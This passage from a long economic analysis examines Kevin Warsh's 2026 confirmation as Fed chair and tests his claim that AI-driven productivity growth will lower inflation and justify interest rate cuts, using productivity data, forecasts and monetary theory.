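Only two of the ten Democrats who questioned Warsh, Van Hollen and Blunt Rochester, challenged AI as a reason for lower rates. Most of the others asked about his independence from Trump, his undisclosed investments or the cost of living.

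The three open sceptics also objected for different reasons. Kennedy suspected that the productivity gains were exaggerated. Van Hollen thought they could not come fast enough to justify the cut Trump wanted, and Blunt Rochester objected to betting on them before the data were available. No senator asked about the neutral rate, so nobody challenged Warsh on the possibility that AI would raise it and leave less room for a cut.

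### The charge of political convenience

Senators also complained that Warsh had changed his views to please the president. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, called him Trump's "sock puppet". She said he had wanted high rates after the 2008 crisis, then called for a pause in rate increases after being passed over for Fed chair in Trump's first term. By her account, he went back to criticising rate cuts after Trump left office and wanted them again once Trump returned. Van Hollen said more mildly that Warsh's position seemed to "shift with what's politically convenient".

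Near the end of the hearing, Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, asked Warsh whether his thinking had evolved. "My opinions change when the facts change," Warsh replied. He had sounded hawkish when rates were at zero, the balance sheet was growing and the economy was booming. In 2018, he had called it a mistake for the Fed to raise rates while markets were slumping and the economy was weakening.

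The principle is sensible, but neither example answers the charge. Van Hollen had complained about Warsh's hawkishness just after 2008, when the economy was weak and unemployment was very high. In 2018 Trump was president and wanted lower rates, so that example fits Warren's explanation as well as Warsh's. Warsh also did not explain his most recent change, from criticising a rate cut in September 2024 to demanding cuts in 2025.

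Two senators raised the question again in writing. Warren pointed out that core inflation was about a percentage point higher than it had averaged during Warsh's years as a governor, and that unemployment was lower, and asked how he could now favour cuts. Warnock asked what data, if any, had changed his economic views in the past year. AI was the obvious answer to both, but Warsh told Warren that he believed in reforming how the Fed collects and interprets data, and told Warnock that he continually reviewed his sources and assumptions. Neither reply identified the facts that changed his mind, though this doesn't prove that he changed it for political reasons.

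Several senators also asked whether he had promised Trump a rate cut. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, noted that Trump had told CNBC that morning he would be disappointed if his new chair did not cut rates right away. Warsh said Trump had never asked him to commit to any rate decision and that he would have refused. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, read out a December *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump had pressed Warsh on whether he could be trusted to support cuts. The report said Trump had confirmed this to the paper. Warsh said the reporters needed "better sources or better journalist standards".

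Trump had little need for a promise from Warsh, whether or not he asked for one, because a president can choose a candidate whose stated views already match his own. Gallego's written questions quote a February interview in which Trump said that if Warsh had come in wanting to raise rates, "He would not have gotten the job, no." Cramer considered this normal, saying that presidents who want lower rates will naturally nominate people who have said that rates could be lower.

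None of this shows that Warsh was wrong about AI, because a forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a convenient reason to make it. Such a reason matters more for his claim that the Fed should act before the data confirm the productivity gains. If official figures cannot yet show whether the gains are real, the public has to rely on rate-setters' judgment and on their having reached it independently.

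### Tillis's hold and the confirmation vote

The immediate obstacle to Warsh's confirmation was a criminal investigation unrelated to AI or his views on interest rates. The Justice Department was investigating Powell over the renovation of the Fed's headquarters and his testimony to Congress about it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, considered the investigation bogus and a threat to the Fed's independence, and refused to support any confirmation while it continued. Republicans had a 13 to 11 majority on the committee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the vote would have been tied if Tillis had joined the Democrats.

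At the hearing, Tillis asked Warsh no questions. He called Warsh's credentials impeccable and spent his time defending the building project's cost overruns. He put these at roughly $730 million after inflation and thought they were mostly legitimate. He also told colleagues who feared that Trump could control rates through a new chair that Warsh would have to persuade a majority of the rate-setting committee, and that a chair who tried to decide alone would fail.

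On 24 April, three days after the hearing, Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the District of Columbia, closed the investigation and left the question of the building costs to the Fed's inspector general, according to Central Banking's *DoJ drops Powell probe, clearing way for Warsh*. A federal judge, James Boasberg, had already found that the investigation was an abuse of the Justice Department's power. Senator Thom Tillis ended his hold on 26 April, saying in a statement from his office (2026) that he took the department at its word that the case was closed.

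The Senate voted twice, because the Fed's chair must also be a member of its board. On 12 May it approved Warsh for a 14-year term as a governor by 51 votes to 45 (Bloomberg Law, *Warsh Confirmed to Fed Board, Still Awaiting Vote on Chair Post*, 2026). The next day it confirmed him as chair for four years by 54 to 45, the narrowest margin ever for the post (Treasury and Risk, *Senate confirms Warsh to lead Fed in narrowest ever vote*, 2026). Janet Yellen had won by 56 to 26 in 2014. Every Republican senator supported Warsh, including Kennedy, and so did one Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania (Grossman, *Kevin Warsh Is Confirmed as Fed Chair in 54–45 Senate Vote*, 2026).

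Warsh took the board seat of Stephen Miran, according to Roll Call's *Warsh confirmed to lead Federal Reserve* (2026). Miran had already been voting for cuts, so Warsh's arrival did not give supporters of lower rates an extra vote.

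## First premise: AI will raise productivity growth soon

American businesses produced 2.1 percent more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That rate is healthy, but it only matches the average since 1947. Warsh's argument depends on AI pushing productivity growth well above that average, and soon enough to affect interest rates over the next year or two.

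Warsh spoke of potential output growing by 3 percent a year instead of 2. Output growth is approximately productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, and hours have grown by about 0.4 percent a year since the end of 2019. At that rate, productivity would have to grow by about 2.6 percent a year for output to grow by 3 percent. That is half a percentage point faster than productivity grew in the latest year.

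### How the government measures output per hour

Government statisticians measure productivity indirectly, by dividing an index of output by an index of hours worked, according to the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Statisticians measure output by taking gross domestic product (GDP) and subtracting what government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms produce. The remaining "nonfarm business sector" made up about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. They also adjust for inflation, so higher prices alone do not count as more output.

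The hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, who report the hours they pay for. The bureau subtracts paid leave and adds off-the-clock work, which it estimates from a survey of households. The household survey also provides the hours of the self-employed and of unpaid workers in family businesses.

In 2025, output grew by 2.5 percent and hours by 0.4 percent:

1.025 ÷ 1.004 ≈ 1.021

Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent. The calculation doesn't show why, because productivity rises whenever output grows faster than hours worked, whether the reason is a chatbot, a new motorway or a good year for sales.

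The bureau publishes quarterly figures as annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. A quarterly figure of 3.6 percent means that output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent in three months. A small error in measuring one quarter's growth therefore becomes about four times as large in the published rate.

### Productivity growth from 2024 to 2026

The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 are those the bureau published in September. The quarterly rate for the third quarter comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

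| Quarter | Change from previous quarter, annual rate (%) | Change from a year earlier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2024, second | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 2024, third | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 2024, fourth | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2025, first | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| 2025, second | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 2025, third | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2026, first | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 2026, second | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2026, third | 3.6 | 2.1 |

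In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at its fastest quarterly rate in a year, yet the yearly growth rate slipped to 2.1 percent, near the bottom of its range since late 2024. It slipped because it no longer included the third quarter of 2025, when productivity grew at a rate of 5.2 percent. People can choose between the quarterly and yearly figures to argue for or against a productivity boom, but the yearly figure is the better guide because it is less erratic.

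Productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since the fourth quarter of 2019, which the bureau treats as the start of the current business cycle, up from 1.5 percent a year in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019. Growth has picked up since the 2010s, but it has only returned to about its average since the Second World War, so whether there is a boom to explain depends on which period is used for comparison.

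The estimate of productivity growth also depends heavily on the starting date. The bureau's figures imply that output per hour was already about 6 percent higher in 2021 than at the end of 2019, a gain of nearly 4 percent a year. From 2021 to the middle of 2026, it grew by only about 1.5 percent a year, the same as in the previous cycle. Growth measured from 2022 is higher, at about 2.3 percent a year, partly because productivity was recovering from a 1.5 percent fall that year. ChatGPT became available near the end of 2022, so a chart that begins there makes it look as if AI started an acceleration.

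Warsh could point to stronger productivity growth at nonfinancial corporations, which account for about half of GDP. Their output per hour rose by 2.9 percent in 2025 and by 3.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If the whole economy did as well, productivity growth would reach his figure of 3 percent. But these corporations' productivity had already grown by 2.8 percent in 2024, so the recent growth is more a continuation of a high rate than a new acceleration.

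### Other reasons for the rise

The bureau lists several influences on output per hour besides technology, including investment, how fully firms use their capacity, how they organise production, and the skill and effort of managers and workers. Some of these could account for the recent figures without AI.

Ordinary changes in demand are one cause of swings in measured productivity. Firms rarely hire or fire as quickly as their sales change, so output per hour rises when orders jump and the same staff handle more work, and falls when orders slow. From the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, growth in hours stayed between −0.2 and 1.0 percent at an annual rate, while output growth ranged from −0.9 to 5.4 percent. Almost all of the swings in measured productivity therefore came from output. Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) also attributes the weaker productivity figures in the three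 quarters to mid-2026 to slower output. A new technology spreading steadily through offices would not produce this pattern by itself, although it could be adding to underlying productivity growth.

Slow growth in the workforce also accounts for part of the rise in productivity. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, says in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that the labour force was growing slowly and hiring had been weak, which held down total hours. Meanwhile, GDP grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace of the year. This doesn't fully explain how firms produced more with so few extra hours. They might have used AI, bought better equipment or asked more of their staff.

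A frozen job market can also hold productivity down. Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, told Marketplace that people often change jobs to find a better fit for their skills. With few people switching, some stay in jobs where they produce less than they could.

Average productivity also depends on who has a job. Suppose a firm has one worker who produces $60 of output an hour and another who produces $20, for an average of $40. If the second worker leaves and the firm does not replace her, the average rises to $60, although nobody has become any better at the work. Something like this happened in the pandemic, when restaurants, hotels and shops laid off many low-paid workers. It probably explains part of the jump in productivity by 2021, and the return of such workers would help explain 2022, when hours rose by 4.0 percent and productivity fell. Because the layoffs inflated the 2021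 figure, growth since then looks a little worse than it was. A slowdown in entry-level hiring today, whatever its cause, would raise the average again.

Investment matters too, and here AI can raise productivity before anyone uses it. Economists measure the contribution of extra equipment with a formula called growth accounting:

growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

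If capital earns a third of national income and firms increase their equipment per hour worked by 3 percent in a year, that alone adds 1 percentage point to labour productivity growth, as in the example of Beth's table saw. Warsh said in July 2026 that spending on high-tech equipment had risen by nearly 25 percent in a year. The stock of equipment grows much more slowly than spending on it, because one year's purchases are small compared with what firms already own, but it is clearly growing. These productivity gains raise potential output, but they continue only while firms add equipment faster than hours.

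GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's commentary, argues that a shift towards AI investment raises average labour productivity because that investment adds a lot to output and needs little labour. It says AI may have made a few people more productive, but attributes most of the improvement to this "math". If that is right, some of the gain could disappear when AI investment slows, unless businesses are by then getting enough use out of what they have built.

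Manufacturing data provide only weak evidence that AI is behind the national productivity gains. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by about 0.5 percent a year since 2019, far less than in business as a whole. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were responsible, because chatbots do office work rather than factory work. But manufacturing productivity grew even more slowly from 2007 to 2019, at 0.1 percent a year, before chatbots could have affected the figures. The bureau also measures factory output by a different method, so the comparison with business as a whole is loose.

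### Data revisions

Revisions to productivity data can be as large as the AI effect people are looking for. The Productivity Institute reported a first estimate of 1.9 percent productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2025. By September 2026, the estimate for that period was 2.5 percent.

Part of that change came from an annual check of the employment data, according to the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, Americans had worked fewer hours than the bureau had thought, while its estimate of output stayed the same. This raised measured productivity growth without any change in the workplace. Average growth since 2019 went from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, but had fallen to 2.1 by September.

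The quarterly estimates change more as the bureau revises them. It first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent, then cut it to 0.3 percent in June because it had lowered its estimate of output (Quartz, 2026). The September figures show 0.8 percent again. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the estimate fell from 2.8 percent in March to 1.6 percent in September. The bureau has probably revised the second quarter of 2026 as well, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) lists it as 2.1 percent, not 1.4. The higher figure would fit the official yearly rate better, because the four quarters in the table compound to only about 1.8 percent.

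An AI effect of half a percentage point a year would be very valuable if it lasted, but it would be hard to detect amid the noise in the productivity figures. The lack of a clear effect so far is therefore only weak evidence that AI isn't raising productivity. Revisions later revealed an acceleration in the 1990s that the first figures had missed. This supports Warsh's complaint about the data, but it is also easy to mistake noise for a boom.

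### Warsh's own account in July 2026

As chair, Warsh has not credited AI with the recent productivity growth. In remarks that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 14 July, he called it strong but described it as "predating gains from AI adoption". He also said "we don't know" how far the economy will benefit from the AI buildout.

The timing supports him, since much of the improvement since 2019 had already happened by 2021. His statement is compatible with the first premise as a forecast. It may even strengthen the premise, because if productivity can grow by more than 2 percent a year before AI contributes much, AI could add to an already decent rate. But it removes the most convenient evidence for the premise. In December he had thought the statistics might be missing faster growth. By July he accepted that they showed it, but attributed it to something other than AI. The case for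 an AI boom then has to rest on what AI will do, which cannot be established from past figures.

### How long electricity took

In a speech on 17 February 2026, published as *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly considered how long such a boom might take. She said that "transformations take time" and used electricity as her main example.

By her account, electricity did not raise productivity growth across the economy until nearly 100 years after Michael Faraday's experiments with electric current around 1830. Inventors first had to develop the light bulb, the electric motor and the "unit drive", which gives each machine its own motor, and builders had to lay out a grid. Even then, factories that only replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little. The large gains came when firms redesigned the factory floor and retrained their workers.

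Daly saw many firms at the earlier stage with AI. She gave the example of lending, where several financial firms use AI to review the documents in a loan application or to check the final version. This saves time and money, but the rest of the process stays as it was. She compared it to putting an electric motor in a factory built for steam.

The comparison with electricity is more useful for explaining the delay than for predicting its length, which depends on when the count starts. Daly dates AI from the 1940s and 1950s, when researchers first worked on neural networks, so on her timeline it is already some 70 years along. It has barely begun if the starting point is ChatGPT. Businesses can also start using a chatbot without waiting for power lines to reach their building, although AI does need data centres and power. Daly thought it possible that generative AI was still too new for its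 effects to show up in national figures, and also possible that it was useful but not the invention that reorganises the economy.

In a separate interview, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy*, Daly distinguished a one-time improvement in the level of productivity from sustained growth. Suppose AI makes the economy 3 percent more productive over three years and then has no further effect. Productivity growth rises by a percentage point for those three years, then returns to its old rate. People stay 3 percent richer, but if a forecaster mistook those years for a new trend, their overestimate of potential output would grow by a percentage point each year afterward. Daly called it "undeniable" that productivity growth had gone up but was less sure how long this would last.

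### How economists forecast the gains

Since the past figures settle so little, many forecasts start from the tasks that people do at work. The basic formula is short:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Making a task cheaper raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of total costs. In an economy that spends $100 on all its work, AI that cuts the cost of $10 worth of tasks by 20 percent saves $2. The same output now costs $98, so the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same labour and capital.

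The economist Daron Acemoglu took this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Daly cites the paper when she says that most economy-wide studies find limited evidence of an AI effect. Because the formula is simple, anyone who disagrees with a forecast can identify which input they think is wrong.

The share of tasks is the product of three guesses: the share AI can help with, the share of those where it would be cheaper than the old way after the costs of software, training and checking, and the share of firms that will adopt it within the forecast period. If AI could help with half of all tasks, it saved money in half of those, and half of firms adopted it within ten years, the share would be 12.5 percent. A forecaster who agreed about what AI can do but assumed that firms would use it wherever it could help would get 50 percent, four times as much.

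AI reduces a task's cost by a smaller percentage than it reduces the labour needed when labour is only part of that cost. If AI halves the labour and labour is 60 percent of the cost, the saving is 30 percent, before the cost of the AI itself.

The inputs below are illustrations, not anyone's estimates. They show how quickly the answer changes:

| Share of tasks after ten years | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | TFP gain per year |
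|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.1 points |

Forecasts of productivity gains over ten years are easily confused with forecasts of annual gains. A 2 percent gain over a decade adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, too little to change a decision about interest rates.

How much AI would have to add to productivity growth to support Warsh's argument depends on how fast productivity would grow without it. If productivity kept growing by 2.1 percent a year, AI would have to add about half a percentage point to reach 2.6 percent. If growth without AI fell back to 1.5 percent, as in the previous cycle, AI would have to add 1.1 points, which would require inputs like those in the last row of the table.

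Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP, which helps Warsh's argument. When work becomes more productive, firms invest in more equipment, which raises output per hour further. If capital earns a third of income and firms have time to adjust fully, a 1 percent gain in TFP eventually raises output per hour by about 1.5 percent. The 0.7 points a year of TFP growth in the third row would then become about 1.1 points of labour productivity growth. Some forecasts therefore differ only because one measures TFP and another measures labour productivity.

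Whether AI raises productivity growth soon depends on how quickly firms adopt it. If AI saves a quarter of the cost of each task it affects, adding half a point to annual TFP growth requires firms to extend it to another 2 percent of the economy's tasks every year, and adding a full point requires another 4 percent. Even if AI raises TFP by 10 percent over ten years, the gain might be 0.2 points a year for the first five years and 1.8 points a year for the next five. In that case, the optimists would be right about the decade as a whole, but a central bank that cut rates at the start would have acted years too early.

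The formula also leaves out much of what made electricity important. It includes savings on existing tasks, such as replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but not redesigned factories, new kinds of products, or faster scientific research, which could keep productivity growing faster instead of raising its level once. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much weight to give these possibilities. Their timing is also the hardest to predict, so they support the claim that AI will eventually transform the economy more strongly than the claim that it will do so in time for the Fed's next few decisions.

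### What firms report

Daly said that, in case studies, firms cut costs by using AI to automate work in call centres, software development, financial management, marketing and health care. Businesses in the western states her bank covers told it they were saving time and money on consumer research, back-office work, sales and product development. Warsh wanted the Fed to give weight to this kind of evidence.

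Broader surveys give a different impression. Daly cites *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 paper by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. It surveyed more than 5,000 executives and found little effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. She also cites a November 2025 McKinsey survey in which most organisations said that AI had not significantly affected their overall profits.

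The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is the better test of the first premise because they asked executives about productivity directly and did not pick out firms with a success to report. Its main weakness is that it covers the past. The three years to early 2026 include the period when most firms were first trying out chatbots, and Daly noted that the technology was changing quickly and that firms might still be acquiring newer tools, such as AI agents. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI had not produced a boom by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027. Executives may also misjudge their own firm's productivity, which few companies measure the way the government does.

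The McKinsey result is less direct evidence about productivity, because a firm's profits can stay flat while its productivity rises if competitors make the same improvement and they all have to cut prices. Higher productivity with lower prices would support Warsh's argument.

### Why task savings can disappear in national figures

The case studies and the surveys can both be right, because a large saving on one task can be a small saving for the whole firm. Suppose reviewing documents takes a fifth of the labour on a bank loan. If AI halves the reviewing time, the bank saves a tenth of the labour on each loan. Even if AI did all the reviewing instantly, the bank could save only a fifth, because people would still have to do everything else. If another step causes the delays, customers might not get their loans any faster.

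Time saved with AI raises productivity only when employers get more work done in that time or pay for fewer hours. The official figures are based on hours at work, not effort. If an analyst uses AI to finish a report by noon and spends the afternoon on email, her hours and her firm's output stay the same, though she may say in a survey that AI saves her half a day.

Some gains would not appear in the main productivity series even if firms made good use of the time AI saved. The series excludes government and nonprofit institutions, so AI that helps a teacher in a state school or a nurse in a nonprofit hospital has no direct effect on it. Improvements in quality are also easy to miss. If a law firm charges the same for a more careful contract, statisticians may record no increase in output.

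In other cases, one firm's gain is another's loss. Marketing is on Daly's list of successful uses, but if better advertisements mostly win customers from a rival, total sales barely change. Similarly, if the best companies gain market share, as Warsh expected, their rivals lose it. The economy still gains if business moves to firms that produce more per hour, but by less than those firms' own results suggest.

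Serious adoption of AI could also lower measured productivity for a while, because employees spend hours learning new systems and rebuilding processes, and those hours don't yet produce anything to sell.

Daly suggested looking, in the meantime, for managers who are asking how to change the whole way they produce things. When she and her colleagues at the San Francisco Fed visited firms in the 1990s, those questions struck them more than the many useful computers they found. This test is more demanding than asking whether AI saves a firm money, and more useful than anything in Warsh's written answers to the Senate. Applying it still takes judgment, and Daly drew no recommendation on interest rates from it. In February 2026, the banks in her example were still using AI to speed up steps in the old loan process.

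## Second premise: faster productivity growth lowers inflation

If the banks in Daly's example use AI to cut the labour that goes into each loan, they can charge borrowers less, pay their staff more or keep the saving as profit. Only lower charges reduce inflation directly. Warsh's second premise therefore depends on productivity gains holding down prices. Economists give two reasons to expect this. Firms' costs grow more slowly, and the same amount of spending is spread over more goods.

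### Unit labour costs

A firm's unit labour cost is what it pays in wages and benefits for each unit it produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing hourly compensation by output per hour, so:

growth in unit labour costs ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity

If pay rises by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, unit labour costs rise by 2.5 percent. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5 percent and pay still rises by 4 percent, unit labour costs rise by only 1.5 percent. Firms can then raise prices one percentage point more slowly and keep the same profit margin.

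Inflation falls by the full point only under three conditions:

- Pay growth does not speed up. If workers win raises of 5 percent because they produce more, unit labour costs grow by 2.5 percent again.
- Competition forces firms to pass the saving on to customers.
- The gains are broad. If the extra point of productivity growth comes only in firms that make up a tenth of the economy, average unit labour costs slow by just 0.1 points.

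Warsh's November 2025 column is in tension with the first condition. In a passage that Hetzel quotes, Warsh promised both lower inflation and "significant increases in real take-home wages". Real wages are wages adjusted for inflation, so they rise if pay grows faster or if prices grow more slowly. AI could do both, but if half of the productivity gain goes into faster pay growth, only half is left to lower inflation.

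Even when all three conditions hold, inflation falls by only about as much as productivity growth rises. Kedia cites forecasts that AI will add 0.07 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. At the low end, the effect on inflation would be too small to notice.

### Pay, profits and prices in 2026

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in nonfarm business rose by 3.7 percent and productivity by 2.2 percent, so unit labour costs rose by only 1.4 percent. Newsroom America reported that they fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter. If prices had changed at the same rate as unit labour costs, inflation would have been below the Fed's 2 percent target. But Warsh (2026) put PCE inflation at 3.7 percent in his August speech *In Our Time*, given at the Kansas City Fed's conference in Jackson Hole.

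The first condition held easily. Pay did not catch up with productivity, and after inflation it fell by 0.1 percent over the year.

The second condition did not hold. Nonlabour payments are the part of a price that does not pay for labour: profits, interest, rent, depreciation and taxes, including tariffs. Across the business sector, prices rose by 4.7 percent in the year to the second quarter. Labour makes up a little over half of the price, so the 1.4 percent rise in unit labour costs accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of the increase. Nonlabour payments per unit of output rose by 8.8 percent and account for nearly all the rest. At nonfinancial corporations, unit labour costs rose by 0.4 percent and profits per unit by 17.8 percent. Warsh said in August that profit margins were "quite elevated, relative to history".

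Labour's share of income is the percentage of business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It falls when prices rise faster than unit labour costs. In the second quarter it was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces that long predate chatbots, such as weaker unions and globalisation.

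Later revisions seem to have made the latest fall in labour's share smaller. The September figures for business imply a fall of about 3 percent over the year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), updated in November, shows a fall of 1.8 percent. It also shows a fall of 1.6 percent in the year to the third quarter, as prices were still rising faster than labour costs.

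Weak competition is only one possible reason for high profits. The war with Iran raised the price of oil, so American oil producers earned more on every barrel without any change in productivity. The Market Monetarist's *The Forgotten Greenspan Rule* attributes high profits to a series of policy shocks (budget deficits, tariffs and war) and a change in how the Fed sets policy. If demand is strong enough, a firm whose costs fall doesn't need to cut its prices.

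Productivity gains may still have restrained inflation, because without them labour costs would have grown faster and inflation might have been higher. High margins also leave firms room to cut prices later. At Jackson Hole, Warsh asked how much of the surplus from AI would go to "owners of scarce assets", such as AI labs and chipmakers, and how much would eventually reach businesses and consumers, but he left the question open.

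He also cast doubt on the link between labour costs and prices, saying that wage growth had long ceased to be "a reliable indicator of future inflation". He cited two Fed studies from 2023, one of them Adam Shapiro's *How Much Do Labor Costs Drive Inflation?*, which found that labour costs explained little of the inflation that followed the pandemic. This supports Warsh's attack on the "dogma" that inflation comes from workers earning too much. But if faster growth in labour costs does little to raise inflation, there is little reason to expect slower growth to lower it. Warsh's premise is stronger if it relies on his own theory of inflation, which is about money.

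### Money and government spending

In *Commanding Heights*, an April lecture at the International Monetary Fund, Warsh (2025) blamed the inflation of the early 2020s on a "surge of government spending and printing". He argued that the Fed's bond purchases made government borrowing cheaper, which made it easier for Congress to spend.

In a *Barron's* column written with a colleague, the economist Peter Ireland describes Warsh's position as "practical monetarism," in which the Fed still sets interest rates but watches money growth for signs of inflation. Milton Friedman went further and wanted the Fed to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate. In a 2022 essay quoted in Basis Point Insight's *A Monetarist Renaissance?*, Warsh wrote that the "quantum and velocity of money" have an important bearing on prices.

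Friedman's identity, with total spending split into the amount of money and the speed at which it changes hands, gives:

inflation ≈ money growth + velocity growth − output growth

The figures below are illustrations, in percent a year:

| Case | Money | Velocity | Output | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| AI raises output growth | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| AI raises output growth, and people spend their money faster | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
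| AI raises output growth, and a rate cut speeds up money growth | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, inflation falls by one percentage point whether the gains go to workers or to shareholders, because total spending grows at the same rate as before and there is more to buy.

The identity is always true, because economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the amount of money. They can use it to predict inflation only if they can also predict money growth and velocity. James Galbraith, an economist who advised Congress when the Fed was targeting the money supply in the early 1980s, dismisses the revival of these ideas as "soft monetarism". He objects that velocity is not stable, according to The Star's *Monetarist resurrection, or timely inflation rethink?* (2026).

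During the pandemic, M2, a measure of money that includes cash, bank deposits and some money-market funds, grew by about a quarter in the year to early 2021. In February 2021, Powell told senators that this growth had no important implications for the economic outlook. Inflation soon rose sharply, and Ireland argues that the Fed would have raised rates sooner if it had watched the money supply. But people were saving the money in 2020, which made velocity fall sharply, so M2 was a poor guide to when inflation would rise.

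Hudson Bay Capital's *A Return to Monetarism?* (2026) deals with unstable velocity by using a model from Greenspan's time at the Fed, called P-star. It estimates the price level that the current amount of money would support once velocity returned to normal and output reached its potential:

P* = money × normal velocity ÷ potential output

Inflation tends to rise when actual prices are below P* and fall when they are above it. AI that raised potential output by 1 percent would lower P* by about 1 percent, which is the most precise form of Warsh's premise.

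The model's results for July 2026 only partly support Warsh's argument. Most measures of money implied that the Fed's policy was neither raising nor lowering inflation, so the high inflation of recent quarters might not come from excess money. That would count against Warsh's view that inflation comes mainly from government spending and money printing. But the same measures suggested that inflation would not persist, which is a reason to expect lower rates that doesn't depend on AI.

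### Cheaper software and the general price level

In 2025 Warsh told CNBC that AI would make "almost everything cost less". A fall in the price of only a few things is easier to achieve but lowers inflation much less. If households spend 1 percent of their budget on software and its price drops by 30 percent, this directly lowers inflation by 0.3 percentage points for one year. If they spend the savings on restaurant meals, restaurants may raise their prices, which would offset part of that decline.

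Rapid progress in one part of the economy can make other things more expensive. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in a fifth of the economy and not at all in the rest. Employers compete for the same workers, so pay rises by 4 percent everywhere. Unit labour costs then fall by about 6 percent a year in that fifth and rise by 4 percent elsewhere, for an average increase of 2 percent. Software gets cheaper every year while childcare and haircuts get more expensive. Someone who looked only at software prices would badly overestimate how much AI had lowered inflation.

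To gauge how widespread price increases are, Warsh reported at Jackson Hole that 54 percent of the 199 components of the PCE index had risen in price by more than 3 percent over the previous year. That share was down from a peak of about 77 percent after the pandemic, but still above the 32 percent of the two decades before it. AI may have been holding down some prices in the summer of 2026, but prices were not falling for "almost everything."

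### A one-time drop and a lasting one

At a Hoover Institution conference in May 2025, Warsh said that inflation was the "second- and third-order consequence" after a shock, not the first change in the price level. "Inflation is a choice," he said, arguing that a pandemic or a foreign war may push prices up once but that the central bank decides whether they keep rising. Conversable Economist's *A Foretaste of Warsh as Chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026) reproduces the remarks.

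The same reasoning applies to a shock that pushes prices down. With a one-time productivity gain of 3 percent spread over three years, inflation could be as much as a percentage point lower in each of those years. It would then return to its old rate, although prices would stay about 3 percent lower than they would otherwise be. For AI to be "structurally disinflationary", as Warsh told Sadi Khan, productivity growth would have to stay higher. Even then, if the Fed chooses the inflation rate, AI can only change the interest rate the Fed needs to reach its target.

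### How quickly inflation responds

Economists have tried to measure how inflation reacts to a "technology shock", an unexpected change in how much the economy can produce from the same labour and capital. Luigi Paciello (2011), in *Does Inflation Adjust Faster to Aggregate Technology Shocks than to Monetary Policy Shocks?*, examined US data from 1959 to 2007. Over the whole period, inflation adjusted much faster to technology shocks than to the Fed's policy changes, but when he split the data at 1980, he found this difference only in the later years. If inflation still behaves as it did in those later years, it could respond to AI fairly quickly, which would help Warsh's argument.

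But unlike AI, past shocks took most people by surprise. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) is a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. It models how expectations affect inflation when AI permanently raises productivity, by different amounts in different industries. In the model, if households and firms do not foresee the gains, inflation falls at first, then rises moderately as demand catches up with supply. If they do foresee them, they spend more before the extra output exists, and inflation rises immediately.

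The second case looks closer to 2026. Warsh said in August that a lot of capital was going into AI infrastructure and that expectations for company earnings were high. A model can't show how much inflation would rise at first in practice, but it shows that the second premise may hold in the long run and still fail in the first years of a boom that everyone expects.

### Why lower inflation does not by itself justify a rate cut

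Slower growth in costs and faster growth in output both lower inflation if the growth of spending stays the same, but a rate cut changes the growth of spending. Ireland points out that the Fed lowers interest rates by injecting funds into the banking system, which makes the money supply grow faster. In the last row of the table, the faster money growth cancels the whole benefit of AI.

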